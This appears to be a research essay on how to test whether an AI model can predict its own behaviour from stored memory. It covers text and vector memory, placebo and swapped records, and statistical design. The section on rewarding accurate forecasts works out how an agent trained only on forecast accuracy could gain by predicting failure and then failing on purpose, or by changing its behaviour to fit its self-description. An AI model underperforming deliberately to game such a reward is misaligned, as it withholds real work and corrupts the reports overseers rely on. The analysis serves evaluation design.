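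The gains also didn't extend reliably to exam accuracy or caving to pressure. Blandfort and Pawar separately trained models to predict features of single answers, as Binder and colleagues had done. Llama's accuracy at this rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but its average score for predicting rates of behaviour from a description rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

### Switching memory on and off twice

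Researchers can test whether memory improves the forecasts or makes the behaviour easier to predict by controlling it separately at each stage. The assistant makes its forecasts once with its record and once without, and does the jobs once with its memory and once without. The researchers can then score each set of forecasts against both sets of results, which covers all four combinations without further runs.

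Suppose the assistant forecasts, for each of many ambiguous dates, whether it will read the day as coming first. The invented figures below are the proportions of correct forecasts.

| | Memory off when behaving | Memory on when behaving |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off when predicting | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Memory on when predicting | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Switching memory on at both stages raises accuracy by 0.20. Giving the record only to the forecaster adds 0.06 (0.66 − 0.60). Giving it only to the assistant while it works adds 0.12 (0.72 − 0.60). The remaining 0.02 is an interaction, which means that the record helps the forecaster slightly more when the assistant also has its memory at work:

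0.80 − 0.66 − 0.72 + 0.60 = 0.02.

The 0.12 difference may involve no self-knowledge. Suppose the assistant without a record forecasts that it will read every date day first. If it reads 60 per cent of dates that way without memory, this forecast scores 0.60. If old transcripts lead it to copy its usual reading, it may read 72 per cent of dates day first, and the same forecast scores 0.72.

When memory helps the assistant improve, its effects on prediction and behaviour can cancel out in the score. Suppose the four scores were 0.60 with memory off throughout, 0.75 with it on only for predicting, 0.50 with it on only for behaving, and 0.62 with it on for both. Memory improved forecasts of the memory-free assistant by 0.15, but the change in behaviour then lowered the score by 0.13. The total gain of 0.02 could be mistaken for a failure to learn.

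Blandfort and Pawar's experiment provides three of the four scores, though it used training instead of memory. For Llama, the score was 0.46 when neither the forecaster nor the behaviour was trained, 0.74 when only the forecaster was trained, and 0.93 when both were. The missing score would compare the original model's forecasts with the trained model's behaviour. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the rise from 0.74 to 0.93 came from the behaviour becoming easier to predict.

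The right way to switch memory off depends on the form of the memory. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, altered stored experience in four agent systems. Emptying raw transcripts, or replacing them with irrelevant ones, usually lowered performance substantially. Corrupting condensed summaries made little difference, even in stronger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a system that stored only summaries, removing them lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing their text with meaningless characters hardly lowered it.

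An assistant with short notes might therefore use them to predict its behaviour but largely ignore them when doing the task. The results also suggest adding a placebo record when measuring behaviour, since an empty memory can change performance for reasons unrelated to the record's content.

The memory must also stay fixed during the test. If the assistant saves new notes after each job, the later jobs test a different system from the one that made the forecasts, so the researchers should restore the same memory before every job. They should also estimate the noise ceiling separately for each kind of behaviour, because even a perfect forecaster would score higher on a more repetitive assistant.

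### Which comparison shows self-knowledge?

If memory counts as part of the model, the behaviour to predict is what the assistant does with its memory on. The fair comparison is then between 0.80 and 0.72, so the record has improved the assistant's predictions of itself by 0.08. The other 0.12 reflects a change in the assistant, which could also improve the forecasts of an outsider who had never used the record.

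For a question about the weights alone, the comparison is between 0.66 and 0.60. That comparison would matter to a developer who plans to clear the memory before giving the assistant to a new customer. A user who only wants to know whether to trust the assistant's forecasts can look at the 0.80 and ignore how it came about.

To show that the 0.06 or the 0.08 is specific to this model, the researchers would still need to run a record swap and score generic predictions against both kinds of behaviour.

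### Forecasts that make themselves true

The forecast can also change what the assistant does. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls a forecast self-fulfilling if it causes itself to be correct and self-defeating if it causes itself to be incorrect.

People sometimes act to match forecasts of their own behaviour. *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy* (Spangenberg and Greenwald, 1999) reviewed eleven experiments on this. In one, 4 per cent of people who weren't asked for a forecast agreed to collect money for a cancer charity. In a second group, 48 per cent forecast that they would agree, and 31 per cent later did. The forecast was 17 points higher than the rate in the group that made it and 44 points higher than the rate in the other group.

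The largest of the eleven studies, with 1,139 voters, found no effect, perhaps because turnout was already 87 per cent. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, a meta-analysis, found a small positive effect overall, stronger when the behaviour soon followed the question. Spangenberg and Greenwald note that the effect appeared mainly when people couldn't forecast confidently from past experience. If the same were true of language models, a good record would make self-fulfilling forecasts less likely, but no study here tests that.

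Researchers can stop a language model's forecast from influencing the job by putting the two in separate sessions, as long as the assistant doesn't save the forecast in its notes. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) measured signals of states such as interest and wellbeing inside eight models with up to 27 billion parameters. Asking a model to rate its state shifted the signal by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and the rating tracked the signal after the question much better than the signal before it. A question about the length of the previous reply caused an equally large shift. The study didn't measure later behaviour, but it is another reason to use separate sessions.

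Descriptions can also influence behaviour through training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding more documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent, and further training weakened the effect but did not remove it. Training the assistant on its own forecasts could therefore make some of them come true.

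Researchers can test whether a remembered forecast changes behaviour by planting forecasts in the assistant's memory. Suppose the assistant reads 70 per cent of dates day first when it sees no forecast. Researchers then tell one copy that it forecast 20 per cent and another that it forecast 90 per cent. If both copies still read about 70 per cent day first, the forecast has no effect. If the rates move to 45 and 85 per cent, the forecast partly influences the behaviour, and researchers need to check the accuracy of the assistant's real forecasts against its behaviour when it sees no forecast. An assistant that can still see its record while it works could nevertheless form the same expectation again and act on it. Researchers can rule that out too by scoring the forecasts against the assistant's behaviour without memory.

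### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Training a model to forecast itself could reward it for making its forecasts come true. *Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be self-consistent, and treats accurate self-description as one kind of consistency between a model's behaviour and its account of it. But a model can achieve this consistency by changing its behaviour to match its account, as well as by changing the account.

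The usual scoring rules don't prevent this. As *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) points out, earlier work on these rules assumed that forecasts don't influence the events they predict. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used one such rule to train agents to state their chance of completing a task. The reward is 1 minus the squared gap between forecast and outcome. If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected reward for an honest forecast is

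1 − *p*(1 − *p*).

An agent with a 30 per cent chance of success can expect a forecasting score of 0.79 out of 1. If it forecasts certain failure and then gives up, it scores 1, so rewarding forecasts alone would favour giving up.

Hathidara also rewarded success. If success adds 1 to the reward, trying earns an expected reward of 1.09 (0.30 + 0.79) and giving up still earns 1. If accurate forecasting counted twice as much, trying would earn 1.88 and giving up 2, so the agent would again do better by failing on purpose. In Hathidara's experiments on simulated household tasks, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering task success, so the agents didn't appear to be failing on purpose.

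A different difficulty arises when a forecast is self-defeating, because there may be no single correct forecast. Suppose the assistant checks the date format whenever it has forecast an error rate above 50 per cent, and that checking cuts its error rate from 70 to 10 per cent. If it forecasts 70 per cent, it checks the format and the rate is 10 per cent, but if it forecasts 10 per cent, it doesn't check and the rate is 70 per cent. *Conditional Forecasts* proposes a separate forecast for each circumstance through which the forecast could affect the outcome. The assistant can correctly forecast an error rate of 10 per cent if it checks the format and 70 per cent if it doesn't, and researchers can test both forecasts by telling it whether to check.

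## How do the controls work when memory is stored as vectors?

Controls are easy to run when memory is stored as text. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), erasing agents' saved notes lowered success by 14.1 percentage points, and replacing them with notes of the same length from another task lowered it by 11.5. Latent memory consists of vectors, which researchers can't read and edit like notes. They can still run most of the controls by changing the sessions and writing them into memory again. However, swapping records between different models usually fails, and emptying the memory can give misleading results.

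As of early December 2026, no published test appears to have measured how well a model predicts its own behavior from memory stored as vectors. The evidence on these controls comes from systems that remember facts about users or documents.

### How a session becomes vectors

When GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, reads a conversation, it computes a vector of 768 numbers for each token and normally discards it afterwards. Jeong (2026), in *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs*, kept some of this information in a bank of 64 vectors. In most versions of the system, each turn of conversation updates the bank by the rule

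*P*ₜ = 0.95 *P*ₜ₋₁ + *A*ᵀ*V*.

*P* is the bank, *V* holds transformed vectors from the latest turn, and *A* sets how much of each vector goes into each row of the bank. Old content shrinks by 5 per cent per turn as new content comes in.

In one version, extra attention layers let GPT-2 read from the memory bank while it processes new text. In others, the bank enters the computation as if it were earlier text. GPT-2's weights never change. Training adjusts only the parts that read the bank, while the parts that write to it keep their random starting values. After training, the bank keeps changing with each conversation and persists between sessions.

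Jeong tested recall on LoCoMo by asking, after each of 30 sessions, about the facts mentioned so far. The best version gained 9.7 points over the sessions. A model with no memory gained 5.6 points. It can't have learned from the conversations, so the mix of questions must have become easier for it.

The figures also need replication. A companion paper by Jeong, *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs* (2026), reports the same scores to the second decimal place for Flan-T5-XL, a model about 24 times larger. Separate experiments would almost never agree so closely, so the two sets of scores shouldn't count as independent evidence.

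### Does the memory last until the next session?

*LiveMem* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory branch to every layer of Qwen3-4B. The model attends directly only to a window of the most recent text, up to 8,000 or 32,000 tokens in the main tests. The branch updates a fixed-size state with every token and keeps that state after the text leaves the window. On LongMemEval questions whose evidence had all left the window, LiveMem scored more than ten points higher than the unmodified model.

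LiveMem's state does not persist between sessions. The software releases it when the model finishes its response, and a new request starts with a state of all zeros. The spreadsheet assistant could use such a state to remember an early failure throughout a long job, but not to remember it in a new job the following week.

A third system, in *RPMem* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), keeps its memory between sessions and merges each new session into it. A separate, fixed encoder turns the text of each session into vectors. A small trained gate sets how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new session to add. A decoder then turns the result into an adapter for the model that answers.

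### Emptying the memory

Setting every latent memory vector to zero removes the stored history but leaves the trained memory module attached. The module can still change the model's answers without that history.

| Score (%) | Original model | Trained module, no history | Trained module, with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL with Jeong's bank, LoCoMo questions | 6.4 | 3.1 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-4B with LiveMem, sets of Wikipedia questions | 33.6 | 51.2 | 55.1 |

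Zeroing Jeong's memory bank makes the model perform worse than it did without the module. Memory therefore seems to add 10.1 points when measured against the zeroed bank, but only 6.8 against the original model. The module learned to answer questions after a conversation had filled the bank, so a bank of zeros may have been very rare in training. RPMem writes the first session directly into memory, so its gate never has to merge anything with an empty state.

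LiveMem has the opposite problem. Its training examples all began from zeros, so an empty state matches its training. Comparing it with the original model would attribute a 21.5-point gain to memory, but the trained model gained 17.6 of those points when given only the recent text, and the older history added just 3.9.

Training a memory module is therefore another source of prior beliefs. A module trained on logs of AI agents struggling with spreadsheets might lead the assistant to predict that it will fail at spreadsheet tasks before it has any record of attempting them.

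A better placebo is a bank written from neutral sessions, such as conversations about travel or recipes, which contain no episodes of the assistant's own work. This gives the module the kind of state it was trained on and preserves the effects of that training. Comparing the assistant's forecasts with the true bank and with the neutral one then isolates what the record contributed. Comparing the neutral-bank forecasts with the original model's shows how much attaching the module changes the forecasts by itself. Random vectors are a poor substitute because the module may never have processed anything like them either.

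Neutral banks would also help explain a puzzling result in Jeong's work. One version still scored 9 per cent on facts from more than 256 turns earlier, although at a loss of 5 per cent per turn, such a fact keeps about two millionths of its original weight. Some facts may have come up again later in the conversation. The scoring method could also contribute, because it compares each answer with one from a zeroed bank and counts improvements but treats worse answers as zero. Changes unrelated to the stored facts could therefore produce a positive score, and a neutral bank would show how large that effect is.

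### Changing the sessions before writing them

Researchers can't swap two results inside a bank of vectors, so to shuffle outcomes they have to edit the transcripts and have the memory module process them again from the beginning. To remove a session, they have to write a new bank from the remaining sessions, because each update depends on what was already in the bank and they can't subtract one session's contribution. Rebuilding can be quick. RPMem takes 0.043 seconds to write a session, so rebuilding a memory of 64 sessions would take about three seconds.

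The sessions should stay in the same order. In Jeong's bank, a result from 60 turns ago keeps 5 per cent of its original weight, so moving a failure towards the end would make it count for more. Zhao and colleagues found that a new session weakens older memories on the same subject more than those on other subjects. If the assistant did other work between its last spreadsheet and the forecast, every version of the record should include the same amount of that work.

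Researchers should first replay the unedited transcripts and check that the new bank matches the original. A mismatch would suggest that the transcripts are missing something that shaped the original bank, such as hidden reasoning or a tool's output.

They should also check that the results survived being stored. Once the model no longer had direct access to a text, LiveMem did no better than the unmodified model at recovering exact details, such as a number hidden in a long document. Both scored about 20 per cent. If the assistant's memory bank has lost the results of individual jobs, shuffling those results won't change the assistant's forecasts. As with text, a few direct recall questions ("Did the March invoices reconcile?") would reveal the loss.

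### Who can read the vectors?

Another language model can read the assistant's notes but usually can't use its vectors. Goyal and Ray give an example from search, where an embedding model turns text into vectors so that a system can find related passages. They replaced one such model with a newer version. Both versions produced vectors of 1,024 numbers, so old and new vectors fitted in one index without causing an error. But converting half the index raised answer accuracy by only 5.0 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for converting all of it. Swapping incompatible memories could also lead to poor forecasts without any error message, and researchers might mistake those forecasts for evidence that the assistant needs its own record.

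Vectors from one model may not fit in a model of a different size. *Metis* (2026) builds a lasting memory into the model itself and comes in three sizes. Zhao and colleagues point out that the model's design fixes the memory's dimensions, so the memory can't be moved to a different model.

Record swaps should use copies of the language model with the same weights that also share one trained memory module. In Jeong's design, the parts that write to the bank are random, and the parts that read from it learn to interpret what those particular writing parts produce. A second module trained from a different random start would store the same session differently.

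RPMem is a partial exception, because researchers can train a new decoder that lets a different model use existing memories. When Zhao and colleagues switched from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-8B partway through users' histories, the system answered 85.4 per cent of questions about those users' preferences correctly, compared with 91.2 per cent when Qwen3-8B was used throughout. Switching in the other direction gave 76.0 per cent.

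This makes a reader swap possible, but if the second model predicts the assistant badly, its decoder may be the cause. Researchers would first need to check that both models recall ordinary facts from the same vectors about equally well.

### Why a transcript isn't the same information

If the outside model gets a transcript of the sessions while the assistant uses its vectors, the two models are working from different information.

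The transcript contains details that the vectors have lost. *δ-mem* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compressed conversations into a state of 8 by 8 numbers. With the conversations removed from the prompt, adding this state raised Qwen3-4B's LoCoMo score from 3.5 to 8.1 per cent. With the conversations in the prompt and no added state, the same model scored 40.8 per cent.

The vectors may also contain information missing from the transcript. Jeong's bank and LiveMem store information from the model's own computation. If the assistant almost read 03/04 as 4 March before settling on 3 April, the transcript shows only its final choice, but the vectors might preserve a trace of the other reading. This is less likely with RPMem, whose separate encoder sees only the text.

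Researchers can estimate how much these differences matter by also giving the assistant the transcript. The scores below are invented correlations between forecast and measured success rates.

| Forecaster | Memory bank | Transcript | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Neutral | No | 0.20 |
| Assistant | Its own | No | 0.35 |
| Assistant | Neutral | Yes | 0.50 |
| Assistant | Its own | Yes | 0.52 |
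| Outside model | None | Yes | 0.55 |

The assistant scores 0.35 with only its vectors, while the outside model scores 0.55 with the transcript. Most of this gap comes from information the vectors had lost, rather than from the outside model being a better judge, because the assistant reaches 0.52 when it has the transcript too. The vectors add only 0.02 to what the assistant scores with the transcript alone, which is a rough limit on how much useful information the outside model missed by not having them.

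The limit is rough because the assistant may stop using its memory once the text is in its context. Liu and colleagues warn that a model can learn to bypass its memory state if the history always stays visible, so LiveMem's training removes most of the history. The assistant's module should therefore have had some training in using memory and visible text together.

Suppose instead that the assistant scored 0.65 with both. Its vectors would then contain a good deal of information that it couldn't get from the transcript. This still wouldn't establish privileged access, since the outsider never had that information. Researchers could try to supply it by training a simple classifier to predict the assistant's behaviour from the vectors. *NextMem* (2026) takes another approach, with latent memories that the system can turn back into text for an outsider to read. If neither method matched the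 assistant, the reason could still be that they failed to extract everything the vectors contained.

### The nearest experiments

Blandfort and Pawar's fine-tuning experiment came close to testing self-prediction from latent memory, but it put the record of past behaviour into the model's weights and changed the model's behaviour along with its forecasts. Liu and colleagues' survey of metacognition describes studies in which GPT models predicted what they would later remember, but those predictions don't come from a record of the models' past behaviour.

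*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) shows that a vector can hold information about the system it belongs to. Small recurrent networks received one of three internal states only at the start of an episode, but a simple classifier could identify the state from their memory vectors with perfect accuracy at every later step. However, the researchers had assigned the states, so the networks hadn't learned them from experience. The networks also never had to predict their own behaviour.

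*LatentMem* (2026) comes closest to a memory swap. It normally gives each agent in a team latent memories suited to its role. When all the agents got identical memories, performance fell by 2.3 per cent in one team on coding tasks and by 6.5 per cent in a more complex team. The study measured the agents' performance but didn't test whether they could predict it.

Existing memory modules may also be poorly suited to the task. When Zhao and colleagues trained RPMem's gate on one set of questions about users and tested it on another, it scored 38.1 per cent, compared with 45.7 for a gate trained for the second set and 35.3 for averaging the sessions. A module that has learned to keep users' preferences might discard the results of the assistant's own jobs. Researchers would probably have to train one on work episodes with known outcomes, taken from copies with many different habits, so that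 it learns to store results without learning what this assistant tends to get wrong.

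## What would a complete experiment look like?

A complete experiment would run all the controls together, so that each explanation for a better forecast leads to a different pattern of results. The design below uses copies of the spreadsheet assistant and measures how often they read ambiguous dates as day-first. Its numbers are invented except where a source is named.

### Making copies that differ

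The researchers start with 64 copies of one trained model. Half are subjects, which will forecast their own behaviour, and half are donors, which only supply records for the swap. The original weights stay the same in every copy, but each copy gets a small adapter that makes how it reads dates depend on five features of an invoice: its currency, its total, its length, whether it is a scan, and whether the supplier is new. The researchers set the importance of each feature at random for each copy, as in the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues. One copy might read dates as day-first mainly on large invoices in euros, and another mainly on short scanned ones.

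The habit has to follow a pattern like this because the researchers will later ask about new kinds of invoice. If each supplier had its own random rate, a copy couldn't use a record of past suppliers to predict the rate for the next one.

Reynolds (2026), in *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments*, recommends making random assignments with a computer and keeping the seed, so that others can reproduce and audit the assignments. Reynolds also advises randomising the order of the work. If the researchers collected all the forecasts from true records one week and all those from swapped records the next, an unannounced model update could look like an effect of the record.

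Next, the researchers measure each copy's date readings to check that the training worked. They also ask each copy for forecasts without showing it a record, to check that it can't already describe its habit.

Researchers need to record the assistant's behaviour under the same reasoning setting they use in the rest of the experiment. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training data was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A record gathered with reasoning off could therefore describe a habit that hardly appears when the assistant reasons.

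### From sessions to forecasts

Each copy now works through the same 400 invoices over 20 sessions. Software logs each invoice's features and how the copy read its date. Since all the copies get the same invoices, any two logs differ only in the readings. The copies can't see their logs while they work, so memory can't change the behaviour they will have to predict. A second run, in which the copies can read their logs as they work, would show how well the assistant predicts itself in ordinary use.

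For the test, the researchers prepare 20 new kinds of invoice, each with a combination of features that doesn't occur in the logs. Under six conditions, they ask for a forecast of how often the copy will read the day first on each kind.

| Group | Who forecasts, and from what | What its error, minus the error with the true record, estimates |
|---|---|---|
| True record | The copy, from its own log | |
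| No record | The copy, from nothing | The whole effect of the record |
| Placebo record | The copy, from the same list of invoices without the readings | The effect of the readings, apart from length, format and reminders of the task |
| Another copy's record | The copy, from a donor's log under the same heading | How much the forecast depends on the copy's own history |
| Outside reader | Several other models, from the copy's log | Any advantage the copy has over outsiders with the same log |
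| Generic question | The copy and the other models, asked about capable AI agents in general, from nothing | What the record adds to general knowledge of AI systems |

Every subject makes forecasts in all the groups that involve it, each time in a fresh session. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that people can't completely forget their previous thoughts, so this would be hard to do with them. Plunkett and colleagues averaged answers from ten separate sessions to get a more stable estimate, and researchers running this experiment can do the same with each forecast.

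Finally, each subject reads the dates on 100 new invoices of each kind. The researchers score its forecasts against these readings, rather than against the tendencies they tried to train, because training doesn't produce exactly the intended tendency.

### The main estimate

A copy's prediction error is the average gap between its forecast rate and its measured rate across the 20 kinds of invoice. For copy *i*, the main quantity is

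*Dᵢ* = *Eᵢ*(another copy's record) − *Eᵢ*(own record),

where *E* is the prediction error with the record in brackets. If a copy's forecasts are off by 0.20 with a donor's log and by 0.15 with its own, *D* is 0.05. The main estimate is the average of *D* over all the subjects.

The same copy makes both forecasts, and the researchers score both against the same measured behaviour, so differences between copies in forecasting skill or predictability don't bias the comparison. The copy can also use, in both forecasts, anything it learned about its habit during training.

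A donor's log can mislead a copy, so the researchers should also require the true record to do better than both the placebo record and the generic question.

### How many copies?

The number of copies depends on the size of the expected difference, *d*, and on how much *D* varies from copy to copy, measured by its standard deviation, *s*. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level, the researchers need about

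*n* = (2.8 × *s* / *d*)².

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the significance level, and 0.84, which sets the 80 per cent chance. With an expected difference of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the formula gives (2.8 × 0.10 / 0.05)², or about 32 copies. A more exact calculation gives 34, because it accounts for the researchers estimating the standard deviation from the same copies.

Medical researchers use the same method when each patient receives both treatments. A dental trial, *Long-Term Effectiveness of Treating Dentin Hypersensitivity with Bifluorid 10 and Futurabond U*, compared two treatments within each patient's mouth. The standard deviation was also twice the difference the trial was designed to detect, and the researchers calculated that they needed 30 patients.

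The number of copies required rises quickly as the expected difference shrinks. If the true record helped by only 0.025, the researchers would need about 126 copies. A pilot with a few copies would give them a rough estimate of the standard deviation, though it should use different copies from the main experiment.

### Why copies are the unit

The 32 subjects read 64,000 dates in the final test, but the sample size is still 32. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, explain why with an example about mice. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice. Weighing one brain of each sex five times gives ten measurements, and so does weighing five brains of each sex once, but only the second set can be used to compare the sexes. Their rule is that "sample size is where you randomise".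 Here the researchers randomise habits and donor logs across copies, so adding invoices measures each copy more precisely but doesn't increase the sample size.

Researchers often make the mistake of counting repeated measurements as independent. Lazic and colleagues examined 200 animal studies and found that 46 per cent had done this, while only 22 per cent had clearly counted correctly. Language model evaluations have a similar problem when several questions share one passage of text. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for these groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. The software library described in *evalci* (2026) is designed for paired and grouped comparisons.

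Lazic and colleagues also require that units don't influence one another, which is why the design has separate donors. If the subjects exchanged logs, an unusually clear log would affect two values of *D*, its owner's and that of the other subject who read it, so the 32 values would no longer be independent.

The 20 kinds of invoice are also a sample, and a different 20 might give a different answer. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) describes a way to allow for both sources of uncertainty at once. Adapted to this experiment, the method would repeatedly redraw the copies and the kinds of invoice at random, with replacement, and recalculate the main estimate each time. The spread of these estimates gives the confidence interval for the main estimate.

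Even a perfect result from one trained model would apply only to that model. Lazic and colleagues similarly argue that comparing one outbred strain of mice with one inbred strain can't support a conclusion about outbred and inbred mice in general, however many mice of each strain are used. A conclusion about language models in general would require repeating the whole experiment on several models.

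### Noise in the measured rates

Each measured rate contains sampling error, which can make the main difference look smaller than it is. Suppose a copy's true rate on one kind of invoice is 40 per cent, and its forecast is off by 0.05 with its own log and by 0.10 with a donor's. The true difference is 0.05. With 20 test invoices, the measured rate has a standard error of 0.11, and the average gaps between forecast and measured rate would be about 0.097 and 0.122, a difference of 0.025. With 100 invoices, the difference would be about 0.043.

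*Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) describes the general problem that, when outcomes are measured imperfectly, the usual scores reward forecasts of the measurements instead of the truth. Researchers can partly correct for this by also scoring the squared gap between each forecast and the measured outcome. Sampling error adds the same amount, on average, to both forecasts' squared gaps, so it cancels when researchers subtract one from the other.

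Sampling error also makes *D* vary more between copies. Miller's sample-size formula separates this variation, which repeated sampling can reduce, from real differences between copies. A standard deviation of 0.10 is a variance of 0.010. If 0.006 of that came from real differences and 0.004 from sampling, doubling the number of forecasts and test invoices would halve the sampling variance. The required number of copies would then fall from 32 to 26, though extra sampling could never bring it below 19.

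Pairing and repeated sampling together make smaller differences detectable. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two models scoring around 50 per cent must usually differ by 11 percentage points to be significantly different. Comparing them problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Miller advises against simplifying the experiment by setting the model's temperature to zero so that it always reads a given date the same way. Doing so changes the behaviour under study. A copy that would otherwise read a particular date day first 60 per cent of the time might then do so every time.

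### Rules to fix in advance

The researchers should write down the main estimate, the exclusions and the wording of each possible conclusion before they see the results. Otherwise, they could try several scores and report whichever one favours their hypothesis. For some of their comparisons, Blandfort and Pawar prepared a range of conclusions, from "equivalent" to "substantial advantage", and used the confidence interval to determine which one they could draw. Three of their predictions failed on the final test, and they report all three.

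**Held-out conditions.** The test invoices must differ from those in the log in more than name. Otherwise, a copy could repeat the result of the closest entry, which would show little about whether it had learned a general habit. Blandfort and Pawar kept some whole categories for the final test, including every cybersecurity setting in one evaluation. The equivalent here would be to leave one currency out of the logs while making sure the others give enough information to predict what the copy will do.

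A model may refuse to forecast in one group and answer in another. Blandfort and Pawar found that Claude Sonnet 5 answered a question about its history with reasoning on but refused it with reasoning off. If the experimenters left out refusals, they would compare the groups on different sets of invoices, and the missing ones might be the hardest to predict. They could instead count every refusal as a forecast of 50 per cent and report the number of refusals.

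**Constant answers.** A copy that always forecasts 50 per cent may have a fairly small error even though its forecast carries no information about its habit. The researchers should therefore also report the correlation between forecast and measured rates. Blandfort and Pawar set the correlation to zero for constant answers, so repeating one number did not improve a model's result.

**Use of the record.** A copy can receive its record and still ignore it, so the software should log which entries reached the model's context, and a separate session should test recall of them with a few questions. In their study of self-evolving agents, Zhao and colleagues trace this problem to vague summaries, a tendency to favour the immediate context, and tasks the model can already do from training. The records here contain individual readings instead of summaries, which should avoid the first cause. Copies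 that fail the check should stay in the main analysis, because averaging only those for which memory worked would overstate the benefit.

**Known cases.** Kaplan tests the measuring method by comparing two samples of the same unchanged model, which should not differ, and then models with known amounts of harmful training. The researchers could also make extra copies whose adapters give all five features no weight. These copies should do equally well with their own logs and with one another's, and a clear difference would suggest a fault in the procedure. Other copies could have a weak, medium or strong habit, and the advantage of the true record should grow with the habit's strength.

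### Reading the results

The table shows eight patterns the experiment could produce. The figures are invented average errors, and lower is better.

| | No record | Generic | Placebo | Another copy's | Own | Outsider | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | No forecaster got anything useful from the record |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | The record was useful, but the assistant didn't use it |
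| C | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | The assistant fell back on what it already knew about AI systems |
| D | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Memory helped, but not through anything specific to this copy |
| E | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | The wrong record misled the assistant, and its own taught it nothing |
| F | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | The assistant learned about itself, with no sign of privileged access |
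| G | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | The assistant learned about itself and may have privileged access |
| H | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 | Training had already taught the copy to describe its habit |

The main estimate is 0.05 in patterns E, F and G, but E involves no learning. The experiment therefore needs the other groups, even though the sample size is based on a single comparison.

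Pattern D could appear if the adapters made the copies less different than the researchers intended, so that any copy's log showed habits they all inherited from the original model. It could also appear if the logs mainly showed which invoices lead any AI system to read the day first. Running other models on the same invoices would help separate these explanations.

The conclusion in pattern D depends on two errors being equal, and the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that they are. With 32 copies and a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 0.035 either side of the estimate. An estimate of zero would rule out an advantage of 0.05 for the copy's own record, but not one of 0.02. Narrowing the interval to 0.02 either side would take about 96 copies.

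Pattern F would meet the standard for self-knowledge derived from experience. That standard doesn't require the assistant to outperform an outsider, and a tie is quite likely given earlier reader swaps, including those by Xiao and colleagues.

Pattern G needs more checking because the outside models may simply be worse at reading logs. The researchers could repeat the experiment with copies of one of those models as the subjects and the assistant as an outside reader.
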